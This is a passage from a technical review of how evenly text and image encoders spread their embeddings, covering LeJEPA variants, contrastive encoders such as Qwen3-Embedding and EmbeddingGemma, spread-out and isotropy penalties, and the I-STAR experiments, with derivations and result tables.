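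There is also a gap between the theorem and the method. *LocaLeJEPA* (Tandon, Borgi and colleagues, 2026) points out that probes use the encoder's output, while the loss acts on the projection head's output.

UR-JEPA is the most direct test of whether embeddings need to be evenly spread after the head. Le starts from the common hypothesis that natural images occupy a low-dimensional surface, and trains the embeddings to lie near such a surface instead of filling the space. Out of 32 principal axes, the first 20 to 25 carry nearly all the variance, and the rest have four to five orders of magnitude less. UR-JEPA scored 91.4% on the ten-class ImageNet subset, 0.8 points more than LeJEPA, and about the same as LeJEPA on galaxies, satellite images and ImageNet-100. These are small experiments, one of them with a single run, but they suggest that an encoder can leave a quarter of its projected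 dimensions almost empty without a visible loss of accuracy.

Tandon and colleagues, who include Balestriero, also moved away from a single global Gaussian. LocaLeJEPA sorts each batch into clusters by cosine similarity, subtracts each cluster's mean, and pushes the points in each cluster towards a uniform spread inside a ball. It doesn't constrain where the clusters lie, so it doesn't penalise gaps between classes. Tandon and colleagues report higher accuracy than LeJEPA on ImageNet and on every downstream task they tried, with both linear probes and nearest neighbours. They also list other recent targets, including Gaussians confined to a subspace and the uniform distribution on a sphere. The latter has a separate proof of optimality for encoders that fix the length of their embeddings, so which distribution is optimal depends partly on the embedding space.

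The new shapes may not explain these gains. LocaLeJEPA also beat LeJEPA on three smaller encoders when it treated the whole batch as one cluster, with a single ball as the target. In high dimensions, the one-dimensional projections of that ball are almost indistinguishable from those of a Gaussian. In 64 dimensions, for example, they have a fourth moment of 2.91, against 3 for a Gaussian, a difference that would be hard to detect in a batch of a few hundred images. The improvement in that case more likely came from another change, such as subtracting the mean before the test, so that the encoder no longer has to centre its embeddings at the origin.

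## Qwen3 text encoders: why contrastive training can leave embeddings crowded

LeJEPA needs a special penalty because it has no negative pairs. By Wang and Isola's theorem, the negative pairs in a contrastive loss should be enough to spread embeddings evenly, but modern text encoders don't fit this prediction well. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) introduced three encoders built on the Qwen3 language models, with state-of-the-art accuracy at the time. The largest, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, was trained on nearly 200 million examples. Yet in 2026 a researcher measured its embeddings with IsoScore and found them highly anisotropic.

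The possible causes of crowding are low temperature, hard negatives, small batches, the language model the encoder started from, and real similarity among the texts. Several probably act together, but they don't all affect the same kind of evenness.

### More even than an untuned language model

Contrastive training spreads embeddings to some extent. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) trained BERT to pull together two embeddings of the same sentence, each computed with different units randomly switched off, and to push away the embeddings of other sentences. This made BERT's embeddings more uniform, and their average correlation with human similarity ratings reached 0.763, which was 0.042 above the previous best.

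An encoder learns little about meaning from a sentence paired with itself, so much of this gain probably came from spreading the embeddings out. Performance also peaked early, after about 1,000 steps, when Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) trained with this method in *SemCSE*. They suggest that further training with it adds little once the embeddings are uniform enough.

*Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning* (2025) reports that contrastive training on pairs of texts alone also made Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's embeddings of images, sound and video more isotropic, as measured by average cosine.

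But all of these comparisons are with an untuned language model, which is a weak baseline. An encoder can spread its embeddings far more evenly than BERT does and still leave most of its dimensions nearly empty.

### Low temperature makes an offset cheap

*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a full recipe for turning a language model into a text encoder. The recipe uses a temperature of 0.02, batches of 2,048, and one pass through 1.6 million examples. Each query comes with three hard negatives, which are passages that resemble a good answer but aren't one.

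At that temperature, the loss almost vanishes long before the embeddings are even. Suppose a query has cosine 0.8 with its answer and 0.5 with each of 2,047 unrelated passages. Leaving out the hard negatives, the loss is

$$\log\big(1+2047\,e^{(0.5-0.8)/0.02}\big)\approx 0.0006$$

Moving every unrelated passage to cosine 0 would therefore lower the loss by at most 0.0006. At a temperature of 0.2, the same move would lower it from 6.1 to 3.7.

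The fixed-offset encoder from the first section shows why contrastive training can leave embeddings crowded. Its cosines have the form $a+(1-a)\,w\cdot w'$, where $w$ is the evenly spread part. The constant $a$ cancels out of the contrastive loss because it raises the scores of positives and negatives equally, leaving the loss for $w$ alone at temperature $\tau/(1-a)$. An offset with $a=0.5$ therefore has the same effect as raising the temperature from 0.02 to 0.04, and an encoder may still train well at that temperature. Wang and Isola's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes infinitely many negatives. In the example above, it would take about 3.3 million unrelated passages to match the weight of the one correct answer.

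Khreis, Nasr and Hilal (2026), in *Isotropy-Optimized Contrastive Learning for Semantic Course Recommendation*, measured both kinds of evenness at three temperatures. They trained a BERT encoder to match students' interests with 512 engineering courses:

| Temperature | Average cosine | IsoScore | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.833 |
| 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 0.917 |
| 0.01 | 0.469 | 0.082 | 0.925 |

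As the temperature fell, angular uniformity got worse and variance uniformity got better, as one would expect from a loss that separates close neighbours and ignores a shared offset. But the evidence is weak, because the dataset is tiny and the training included an extra penalty on uneven embeddings. The paper also gives untuned BERT an IsoScore of 0.818, exactly the same as the model's average cosine, which looks like a copying error.

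If the pattern holds, temperature can explain a high average cosine but not a low IsoScore. The finding about Qwen3-Embedding-8B concerned IsoScore, so temperature is probably not the main cause there.

The offset isn't always harmless either. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) removed each embedding's component along the mean direction and rescaled the result to length 1. This can change rankings, since texts differ in how much of the shared component they contain. In the 2026 version, Ren and colleagues report significant gains in classification for 29 of 38 encoders. In the first version, they also found that the correction helped more often when the mean vector was longer.

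### Hard negatives take most of the push

Hard negatives make the loss even less sensitive to the overall spread. At a temperature of 0.02, a hard negative at cosine 0.7 gets about 22,000 times the push of an unrelated passage at 0.5. With three such hard negatives and 2,047 unrelated passages, the hard negatives get 97% of the total push, so training mostly teaches the encoder to tell similar texts apart.

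There is some indirect evidence that this matters. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) compares versions of the Llama language models by the average cosine between word embeddings. Unsupervised contrastive training lowered the average, and supervised contrastive training raised it. The supervised models still did better overall on tests of what their embeddings encode. But supervised and unsupervised training differ in far more than their negatives, so the comparison can't show that hard negatives caused the crowding.

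### What small batches can and can't explain

A finite batch limits how many texts the loss compares at once. Lee and colleagues worked out the consequences for $n$ items divided into fixed batches of $m$. At the best possible solution, the average cosine of negative pairs is $-1/(n-1)$ whatever the batch size. Only the variance of those cosines depends on $m$, and it lies between

$$\frac{n-m}{(m-1)(n-1)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n(n-m)}{(m-1)(n-1)^2}$$

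The smallest case has four items in two batches of two. The loss pushes the two items in each batch to opposite points on the sphere, but it never compares items from different batches. The variance of the pairwise cosines is 8/9 if the two batches happen to lie along the same line, and 2/9 if their lines are at right angles. A single batch of four would put the items at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where all the cosines are equal and the variance is zero.

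For large $n$ the upper limit is close to $1/(m-1)$. Since the average cosine is then almost zero, this is also the average squared cosine, and its reciprocal is the number of dimensions in use. So in the worst case every batch spreads out evenly over the same $m-1$ dimensions and leaves the rest empty. An encoder with 4,096 dimensions would then have an IsoScore of 0.50 with batches of 2,048 and 0.015 with batches of 64. This effect alone could therefore produce severe crowding with very small batches, but not with batches of 2,048.

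Assuming fixed batches is reasonable when training makes one pass through the data, because each text is compared only with the others in its batch. The theorem also assumes that the encoder can place each text anywhere, which a real network can't do. When Lee and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100, the variance was 0.165 with batches of 32 and 0.140 with batches of 512. Making the batch 16 times larger removed only 15% of the variance, so most of it had other causes.

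Lee and colleagues then added a penalty that pulls the cosine of every negative pair towards $-1/(n-1)$. At batch size 512 this lowered the variance from 0.140 to 0.092. The penalty also raised accuracy on CIFAR, especially with small batches, and made the results less sensitive to temperature. This is one of the clearer cases in which pushing a contrastive encoder towards evenness helped. However, Lee and colleagues warn that the penalty can suppress variance that reflects real structure in the data.

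### What the language model leaves behind

The embeddings of a text encoder built on a language model start out very crowded, and contrastive training may be too short to undo that. Parupudi measured an IsoScore of 0.004 for the language model Mistral-7B, and 0.008 and 0.028 for two contrastive encoders built on it, E5-Mistral-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. A single coordinate held 3.2% of the variance in Mistral-7B and 2.6% in E5-Mistral-7B, compared with about 0.02% in an even spread. Contrastive training seems to have left most of that concentration in place.

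Chan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the starting model matters. To test whether language models trained to reason make better encoders, they applied the same contrastive recipe to pairs of related models and evaluated the results on MTEB, a large collection of tests for text encoders. Reinforcement learning on the language model made almost no difference, changing the multilingual score by at most 0.2 points in four pairs. But starting from Qwen3-0.6B instead of its base version, which has had no supervised fine-tuning, lowered the score from 53.5 to 41.5.

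They also compared which tokens were close neighbours in a model before and after reinforcement learning. The overlap was 0.48, where 1 means identical lists of ten neighbours, and 0.47 after both models had gone through contrastive training. Contrastive training had made the two models' overall geometry more alike without removing these local differences. These comparisons don't measure isotropy, but they show that 782 training steps can leave some of the original arrangement in place.

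### How many dimensions the texts need

IsoScore measures the share of dimensions in use, so a longer vector needs more active dimensions to reach the same score. Multiplying Parupudi's participation ratios by the length of each encoder's vectors gives the number of dimensions in use:

| Encoder | Total dimensions | IsoScore | Dimensions in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untuned | 4,096 | 0.004 | about 16 |
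| E5-Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.008 | about 33 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 4,096 | 0.028 | about 115 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 0.118 | about 122 |
| BGE-base | 768 | 0.152 | about 118 |
| all-mpnet-base | 768 | 0.222 | about 170 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 384 | 0.370 | about 142 |

The encoder all-MiniLM-L6 has an IsoScore 13 times that of SFR-Embedding-Mistral but uses only about a quarter more dimensions. Parupudi tested ten contrastive encoders, and all except E5-Mistral-7B used between 115 and 170 dimensions, although their vectors ranged in length from 384 to 4,096 numbers.

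The encoders all embedded the same sentences, so the simplest explanation is that those sentences differ strongly in only one or two hundred ways. An encoder that reflects real similarities among texts will then leave most dimensions of a long vector nearly unused. If Qwen3-Embedding-8B used 150 of its 4,096 dimensions, its IsoScore would be 0.036. That would be much lower than all-MiniLM-L6's score, but it would not mean that training had failed.

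However, the texts can't fully explain the crowding. When Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same Wikipedia texts with gte-Qwen2, the IsoScores corresponded to about 22 dimensions with clustering instructions and 280 with search instructions. An encoder can evidently discard differences between texts that a task doesn't need. Qwen3's encoders also let users choose shorter vectors, and training for that may concentrate information in the first coordinates.

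The most likely causes of a low IsoScore are the inherited geometry and the small number of dimensions that texts need. Temperature better explains the offset.

### Adding SIGReg to a contrastive loss

The researcher who measured Qwen3-Embedding-8B then tried to spread a contrastive text encoder's embeddings more evenly with SIGReg, which compares random projections of the embeddings with a standard Gaussian. At first the loss stayed around 5 because of a mismatch in scale. LeJEPA, which introduced SIGReg, leaves the lengths of embeddings free, but contrastive text encoders usually scale them to length 1.

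Let $u$ be an embedding of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and let $a$ be a random direction. The squares of $u$'s coordinates add up to 1, and a random direction picks up an equal share of this total on average. The projection $a\cdot u$ therefore has variance $1/d$, while SIGReg expects a variance of 1. For small variances, the characteristic function is approximately

$$\mathbb E\cos(t\,a\cdot u)\approx 1-\frac{t^2}{2d}$$

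With $d=768$ and $t=3$ this is 0.994, while the Gaussian target is $e^{-9/2}=0.011$, so a perfectly even set of embeddings fails the test about as badly as possible.

Multiplying every embedding by $\sqrt d$ before the test fixes this. The projections of evenly spread embeddings then have variance 1, and their characteristic function at $t=3$ is 0.0108, very close to the target.

The researcher argued that without this correction the penalty rewards crowding. This is true within a single training step, because embeddings can lower the penalty only by increasing their projections onto the sampled directions, which on a sphere means gathering around those directions. But the code draws new directions at every step, and the average of $\cos(t\,a\cdot u)$ over all directions $a$ is the same for every unit vector $u$, so the pulls towards particular directions should cancel out over many steps.

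This leaves a large constant that training can't reduce and a push towards evenness that is too weak to matter. If the embeddings fill 77 of 768 dimensions evenly, the average squared error at $t=1$ is only about 0.00000001 higher than with an even spread across all 768. After multiplication by $\sqrt d$, the difference is about 0.002, roughly 200,000 times larger. The correction is needed mainly because it makes the penalty strong enough to have an effect.

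*Asymmetric Within-Document Predictive Learning for Scientific Document Representation* (2026) handles the mismatch differently, standardising each coordinate of the unit-length embeddings before applying SIGReg. This corrects the scale but prevents the test from detecting unequal variances among coordinates. The paper therefore presents the penalty as a way to discourage collapse, with no guarantee of exact uniformity.

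*Shared Gaussianization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages the embeddings of two views and multiplies the result by a random length drawn from the chi distribution. If the directions are spread uniformly over the sphere, the resulting vectors are exactly Gaussian. In its experiments, ordinary contrastive training reached a lower value of one such penalty than training on the penalty itself did. This suggests that a contrastive loss can spread embeddings very well under favourable conditions, and adds to the case that the starting model and the texts cause much of the crowding.

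### Batches of 64 against batches of 2,048

The researcher tested the corrected penalty on encoders built from Qwen2.5-0.5B with Chan and colleagues' recipe. The baseline used batches of 2,048 and no SIGReg, while the other encoder used SIGReg and batches of only 64. The SIGReg encoder's embeddings were more isotropic than the baseline's, but its MTEB score was slightly lower. In Chan and colleagues' runs, the standard recipe scored 51.25 with this model.

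This is one person's experiment on one small model, and the comparison changes both the batch size and the use of SIGReg. Smaller batches should make embeddings less even, so SIGReg probably caused the improvement in isotropy. But a single pass through 1.6 million examples takes about 25,000 updates with batches of 64, compared with 782 in the original recipe, and the extra updates may have let the encoder move further from the language model's geometry. A run with batches of 64 and no SIGReg would separate these effects.

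The same run would help show whether the lower MTEB score comes from the small batches or the penalty. Zhao and colleagues describe one way a Gaussian penalty can do harm. If the content that two views share doesn't fill the space evenly, an encoder can lower the penalty by encoding details that differ between the views, such as style. The embeddings then look more Gaussian without containing more useful information. In Zhao and colleagues' simple models, a strong enough alignment term removed these details. A contrastive loss also pulls positive pairs together, but at a temperature of 0.02 that pull nearly disappears once the correct match scores clearly higher than the alternatives.

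## EmbeddingGemma: a penalty on similarity between unrelated inputs

Google uses a much simpler penalty than SIGReg in its open encoders EmbeddingGemma (September 2025) and EmbeddingGemma 2 (October 2026). The penalty adds the average squared cosine between the embeddings of unrelated inputs to the loss. Both encoders also train with a contrastive loss, so they are real products of the kind this report covers. But neither of Google's reports compares encoders trained with and without the penalty, and the best controlled evidence is from 2017.

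### The original version, for image patches

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Spread-out Local Feature Descriptors*, introduced the penalty and called it the global orthogonal regularizer. Their encoders embedded small patches of photographs, so that a program could find the same physical spot in two pictures. For $N$ random pairs of patches $x_i$ and $x_i^-$ that don't match, with embeddings of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the penalty is

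$$\ell=M_1^2+\max\Big(0,\,M_2-\frac1d\Big)$$

$$M_1=\frac1N\sum_i f(x_i)\cdot f(x_i^-),\qquad M_2=\frac1N\sum_i\big(f(x_i)\cdot f(x_i^-)\big)^2$$

The targets, 0 for the average cosine and $1/d$ for the average squared cosine, are the values for points drawn uniformly from the sphere.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty with several losses. They set the matching threshold so that the program accepted 95% of true matches, and counted how many false ones it also accepted:

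| Loss | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet | 6.79% | 4.69% |
| Triplet, harder negatives | 6.47% | 4.36% |
| N-pair | 5.29% | 4.98% |

The triplet loss compares one positive with one negative and drops to zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by a set margin. The N-pair loss closely resembles InfoNCE and uses the rest of the batch as negatives. The penalty reduced errors by about a third with the triplet loss but by only 6% with the N-pair loss, where it also made results worse on one of the six combinations of training and test data.

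This seems to be because the N-pair loss had already spread the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues found that without the penalty, the average squared cosine was close to $2/d$ with the N-pair loss, compared with $50/d$ with the triplet loss. Their embeddings had 128 dimensions, so $50/d$ is 0.39. An offset that made the average cosine about 0.6 could produce that value by itself.

The penalty worked less well with 32-dimensional embeddings, and it brought no clear gain on two datasets with only about 200 classes each. Zhang and colleagues explain the second result with the extreme case of two classes. The best arrangement puts the two classes at opposite points of the sphere, where their cosine is −1. But the penalty squares the cosine, so it is as large for this arrangement as it would be if both classes were at the same point.

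### Why one term is enough

Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025), in *EmbeddingGemma*, kept only the second-moment term. For a batch of $B$ queries $q_i$ and their matching passages $p_i$, the penalty is

$$L_S=\frac1{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}(q_i\cdot q_j)^2+\frac1{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}(p_i\cdot p_j)^2$$

They found that this term also pushes the average cosine close enough to zero. To see why, let $M=\mathbb E[zz^\top]$ be the second-moment matrix of one set of embeddings, which is the covariance matrix without subtracting the mean. For two independent embeddings $x$ and $y$ from that set,

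$$\mathbb E\big[(x\cdot y)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[x^\top yy^\top x\big]=\operatorname{tr}(M^2)=\sum_k m_k^2$$

where the $m_k$ are the eigenvalues of $M$. This sum is the squared norm of $M$. The embeddings have length 1, so the eigenvalues add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each equals $1/d$. The minimum is therefore $1/d$, and an encoder reaches it only if $M=I/d$.

Since $M=\Sigma+\mu\mu^\top$, the second moment along the direction of the mean is at least $\|\mu\|^2$. At the minimum, the second moment is $1/d$ in every direction, so

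$$\text{average cosine}=\|\mu\|^2\le\frac1d$$

For EmbeddingGemma's 768 dimensions, the minimum average squared cosine is 1/768, or about 0.0013. An encoder can reach this minimum exactly by placing equal numbers of inputs at +1 on each axis. Above the minimum, the limit on the average cosine is looser, because the average cosine can be as high as the square root of the average squared cosine. For example, an average squared cosine of 0.01 still allows an average cosine of nearly 0.1.

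Vera and colleagues also dropped the $\max$, which had kept the penalty from pushing below $1/d$. This probably matters little because, although individual batches can fall below $1/d$ by chance, the expected value for a fixed encoder can't.

Like whitening, the penalty can fail to detect clumps. The encoder in the axis example has the lowest possible penalty even though its embeddings occupy only 768 isolated points.

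The penalty is also much more sensitive to an offset than to empty dimensions. If an offset gives every pair a cosine of 0.5, the average squared cosine is 0.25. If the embeddings have no offset but fill only 150 of 768 dimensions evenly, it is 1/150, or 0.0067, only 0.005 above the minimum. So unless the penalty has a large weight, it will lower the average cosine far more than it will raise a low IsoScore.

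That makes the penalty a good complement to a low-temperature contrastive loss, which does little to remove an offset. The penalty pushes on a pair in proportion to the pair's cosine, no matter how well the encoder already ranks the right answer.

### The penalty in Google's training recipe

EmbeddingGemma has 308 million parameters and starts from the language model Gemma 3. Besides the penalty, its training uses a contrastive loss with hard negatives, and a distillation loss that pulls its embeddings towards those of a larger encoder, Gemini Embedding.

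The penalty compares queries with other queries and passages with other passages, which EmbeddingGemma's contrastive loss never does. This should also keep the query embeddings from separating from the passage embeddings, as VICReg's separate penalties do for images and text. When the penalty is at its minimum, each set's mean has length at most $1/\sqrt{768}=0.036$, so the two means are at most 0.072 apart.

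Each batch contains examples from a single dataset, because texts from the same task make more useful negatives. The "unrelated" inputs in the penalty therefore often share a style or a subject. To minimise the penalty, the encoder would have to spread each dataset over the whole space, which is a stricter requirement than spreading all texts together. If the texts in a dataset differ in only a hundred or so ways, the encoder can do this only by amplifying small differences.

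*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) extends the encoder to images, audio and video. The first two of its three training stages, on text and then on all kinds of input, are almost entirely distillation from Gemini Embedding 2. The last stage replaces distillation with a contrastive loss and adds the penalty. The contrastive loss now also uses other queries as negatives for a query, and other targets as negatives for a target, to keep queries and targets from settling in separate regions. This duplicates part of what the penalty does, so removing the penalty might have less effect in the newer model.

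### Google's reasons and the evidence for them

Both reports give three reasons for the penalty: it should help the encoder use the full expressive power of its space, make it robust to quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits), and make approximate search more efficient. The 2026 report adds that pushing unrelated pairs towards a cosine of zero makes scores easier to interpret. This is plausible, since an offset is mainly a problem for people who use a fixed cut-off.

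For the first reason, the closest thing to a test is an experiment on EmbeddingGemma 2's last stage. After the second stage, Vera and colleagues either continued distillation or switched to the last stage, for the same number of steps. They evaluated the results on MMEB-v2, a collection of 78 tasks with images, videos and visual documents such as slides:

| Training | Overall | Images | Video | Visual documents |
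|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two stages | 52.27 | 50.10 | 43.26 | 62.26 |
| Continued distillation | 52.28 | 49.74 | 43.86 | 62.40 |
| Last stage | 55.46 | 54.67 | 47.82 | 62.37 |

The last stage raised the overall score by 3.2 points, while continued distillation added nothing. But the last stage differs in its main loss, data and batch size as well as the penalty. Any of these could explain the gain, though the switch from distillation to a contrastive loss on better data seems the most likely cause. The other ablations in the two reports cover choices such as the starting model, pooling and the image encoder, and none removes the penalty alone. Vera and colleagues also don't report IsoScore or average cosine for either model, so it isn't clear how evenly the embeddings are spread.

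The case for robustness to quantization has a sensible mechanism behind it. Rounding adds a small error to every score. In the fixed-offset encoder from the first section, all cosines lie between 0.6 and 1, a fifth of the full range, so an error of a given size is more likely to change the ranking. Vera and colleagues report these average scores for versions of the two models whose weights take 4 bits each instead of 16:

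| Benchmark | EmbeddingGemma, 16 bits | 4 bits | EmbeddingGemma 2, 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual text | 61.15 | 60.62 | 61.36 | 60.96 |
| English text | 69.67 | 69.31 | 68.46 | 68.48 |
| Code | 68.76 | 67.99 | 78.68 | 76.85 |

The losses are small, but that could be due entirely to the 4-bit models' quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding so that the model learns to tolerate it. These figures are also for quantized weights. Vera and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the penalty is meant especially for quantized embeddings, which neither report tests. Rounding error is also a much weaker test than an attack designed to cause mistakes, and neither report includes experiments with adversarial perturbations or corpus poisoning.

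Approximate search programs save time by comparing a query with only part of the collection, such as the documents in a few nearby regions. Spreading embeddings more evenly could speed up the search by making some regions less crowded. But a perfectly even spread would make the search harder, because near and far documents would differ little in their similarity to the query. In 768 dimensions, the cosines of uniformly spread points have a standard deviation of only 0.036. Google reports no measurements of search speed or of how many correct results such a program misses.

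### One-bit embeddings in jina-embeddings-v5

Another pair of production encoders provides some evidence on quantized embeddings. In *jina-embeddings-v5-text*, Akram, Sturua and colleagues (2026) distilled two small encoders from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, froze them, and trained a separate set of add-on weights, called an adapter, for each kind of task. They trained the search adapter with a contrastive loss, distillation and the same second-moment penalty as EmbeddingGemma.

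The most extreme form of quantization keeps only the sign of each number. According to Elastic's *jina embeddings v5 text*, this shrinks a 1,024-dimensional embedding from 2 kilobytes to 128 bytes, with almost no loss in benchmark scores. Jina AI's *jina embeddings v5 text nano* says the penalty keeps the loss under 2 points on MTEB's search tasks.

The penalty should help here. If a coordinate's mean lies three standard deviations from zero, about 99.9% of inputs have the same sign there, so its sign bit is nearly useless. At the penalty's minimum, at most one coordinate can be that lopsided. Sign bits also give every coordinate equal weight, which suits embeddings whose coordinates have equal variance. Still, a loss of under 2 points doesn't by itself show how much an encoder trained without the penalty would lose.

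The penalty is compatible with good search results. The larger of the two encoders starts from the same language model as Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. It averages 63.3 over five groups of search benchmarks, compared with 61.9 for the Qwen encoder, but does worse on the English MTEB search tasks (60.1 against 61.8). It also differs from the Qwen encoder in too many other ways for this comparison to establish whether the penalty helps or hurts.

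Akram and colleagues use the penalty only in the search adapter. They train the clustering adapter by distillation alone and note that clustering requires related documents to lie close together. They don't give this as their reason for omitting the penalty, but it is plausible, since whitening can destroy the distances that clustering relies on.

### Shortened embeddings and MIC

EmbeddingGemma and the Jina encoders let users shorten an embedding by keeping only its first numbers. To make this work, their developers use Matryoshka representation learning, which applies the training losses to several shortened versions as well as to the full embedding. In EmbeddingGemma, these losses include the spread-out penalty. Shortening the embedding from 768 to 128 dimensions still lowers EmbeddingGemma's multilingual search score from 62.5 to 55.3, and that of EmbeddingGemma 2 from 60.8 to 52.3.

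Dang, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *MIC*, tested whether more isotropy would make short embeddings better. They added two penalties to Matryoshka training:

- **An isotropy penalty** on the shortened embedding. It averages the uniformity loss and the coefficient of variation of the dimensions' variances, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean.
- **A redundancy penalty** on correlations above 0.1 between the dimensions that the shortened embedding keeps and those it drops, with a further term that keeps variances from shrinking.

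They trained BERT on 24,000 sentences with SimCSE's contrastive method. They then trained linear probes on Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank. These are the probes' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, times 100:

| Dimensions kept | Matryoshka alone | With isotropy penalty | With redundancy penalty | With both (MIC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 59.5 |
| 32 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 75.7 |
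| 64 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.4 | 83.1 |
| 128 | 83.5 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| 768 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 89.6 |

The isotropy penalty alone adds 2.6 points at 16 dimensions and 0.5 at full length. Together, the two penalties add 13.1 points at 16 dimensions, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. Dang and colleagues describe this as synergy but don't explain why it is so large.

The gain is also unusually large on this dataset. On TweetEval, a tweet classification dataset, MIC beat plain Matryoshka training by only 0.2 points at 16 dimensions and lost to it by 3 points at 32. In a second ablation, on the Emotion dataset, the isotropy penalty alone raised the score at five of seven embedding lengths and lowered it at 128 dimensions and at full length. The paper labels the model in this ablation as BERT, but the scores for plain Matryoshka training and MIC match those it gives elsewhere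 for the smaller TinyBERT.

The benefit may also have little to do with how evenly the final embeddings are spread. Dang and colleagues applied both penalties to two intermediate layers of BERT and scored 59.5 on Banking77 at 16 dimensions. When they applied the penalties only to the last layer, which produces the embedding, the score was 50.4. Most of the gain therefore depends on changing earlier layers.

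With BGE-M3, a larger and more recent encoder, the gain on Banking77 at 16 dimensions falls from 13.1 points to 1.7, and the gain at full length is only 0.5 points. As with whitening and the N-pair loss, an encoder that already separates its inputs well has less to gain. Users who store full-length embeddings would notice little difference, and training with both penalties takes about twice as long as plain Matryoshka training.

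## I-STAR and other tests where less isotropy gave better accuracy

The penalties described so far all push towards a more even spread. Rudman and Eickhoff built one that can push either way and used it while fine-tuning language models (training already trained models further on particular tasks). Accuracy was usually highest when the penalty made the models' vectors less isotropic. These models were not contrastive encoders, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But in later experiments, including one with a contrastive encoder, more isotropy also sometimes gave lower accuracy.

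### Making IsoScore usable in training

A penalty needs a gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, and it must give sensible values on small batches. According to Rudman and Eickhoff, IsoScore fails on both counts. They trace the missing gradient to a step that reads off the diagonal of a covariance matrix. That step is harmless mathematically, and because IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio, one can even write it without a diagonal:

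$$\text{IsoScore}=\frac1{d-1}\left(\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}-1\right)$$

This is a smooth function of $\Sigma$, so the obstacle was the original algorithm and not the score itself.

Small batches are a real problem. Sampling noise adds about $(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2/n$ to $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ in a batch of $n$ Gaussian points, so the participation ratio measured on the batch is roughly

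$$\frac1{PR_n}\approx\frac1{PR}+\frac1n$$

Rudman and Eickhoff tested this with a 768-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 along four axes and 1 along the rest. Its true IsoScore is about 0.87. The formula above would give 0.44 for 700 points and 0.11 for 100 points.

Their corrected version, IsoScore\*, mixes the batch covariance $\Sigma_X$ with a covariance $\Sigma_S$ from 250,000 token vectors, which they recompute after every pass through the data:

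$$\Sigma_\zeta=(1-\zeta)\,\Sigma_X+\zeta\,\Sigma_S$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage. It cuts the noise term from $1/n$ to about $(1-\zeta)^2/n$, so 700 points give 0.54 with $\zeta=0.2$ and 0.84 with $\zeta=0.8$. But the gradient comes only from the batch, and it disappears at $\zeta=1$. The best $\zeta$ was always between 0 and 1. Without shrinkage, performance on one task fell by 0.8% to 6.2%, depending on the model.

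The full method, I-STAR, adds the score to the task's own loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,(1-\text{IsoScore}^\star)$$

Training can lower the loss by raising isotropy when $\lambda$ is positive and by reducing isotropy when $\lambda$ is negative. I-STAR computes the score over the token vectors of all layers together.

### Three language models and nine tasks

Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine tasks. These included judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising paraphrases, and finding answers in a passage. They tried six values of $\lambda$ between −5 and 5, and averaged results over five random seeds. For comparison they also tested CosReg, an older penalty on average cosine. These are the average changes in score relative to fine-tuning without either penalty:

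| Model | I-STAR, best $\lambda$ | Tasks improved by I-STAR | CosReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | +0.50 | 6 of 9 | −1.33 |
| BERT | +0.31 | 8 of 9 | −0.44 |
| DistilBERT | +0.25 | 7 of 9 | −0.31 |

The gains from I-STAR are small, and many are within the variation between seeds. Rudman and Eickhoff also chose among 24 combinations of $\lambda$ and $\zeta$ for each task, which gave I-STAR an advantage over the baseline. The sign of $\lambda$ is more convincing, because the best value was negative for all 27 combinations of model and task. That would be very unlikely if raising and lowering isotropy worked equally well.

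CosReg, which penalizes average cosine similarity, moved the mean of the vectors but left the last layers' IsoScore\* at 0.004 to 0.007, so it didn't spread these models' embeddings evenly either.

However, positive and negative values of $\lambda$ don't have equal room to change isotropy. A last layer that scores below 0.01 has almost none to lose, while a positive $\lambda$ rewards a rise of nearly 1. Positive values also mostly changed the early layers, and the late layers stayed very uneven. The experiments therefore show that disturbing a pretrained model's early layers during brief fine-tuning lowers accuracy. They don't show how a model with evenly spread final embeddings would perform. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that fine-tuning may not settle the question, and suggest trying I-STAR during a language model's original training.

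### How far clusters conflict with isotropy

Rudman and Eickhoff's main explanation is that a good classifier needs clusters, which isotropy prevents. They also found that encouraging isotropy raised the vectors' intrinsic dimension, the estimated number of dimensions needed to describe the data. Earlier work had linked a low intrinsic dimension in late layers to better accuracy.

For the point about clusters, they rely on *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus and Attieh, 2024), which argued that clustering and isotropy are incompatible goals. Clusters require small distances within each class, while isotropy, Mickus and Attieh say, requires large distances between all points. Their conclusion is too strong, because their derivation drops a denominator, as they acknowledge, leaving the total variance, which has no effect on IsoScore. For example, three classes at the corners of an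 equilateral triangle in two dimensions form perfect clusters and have an IsoScore of 1.

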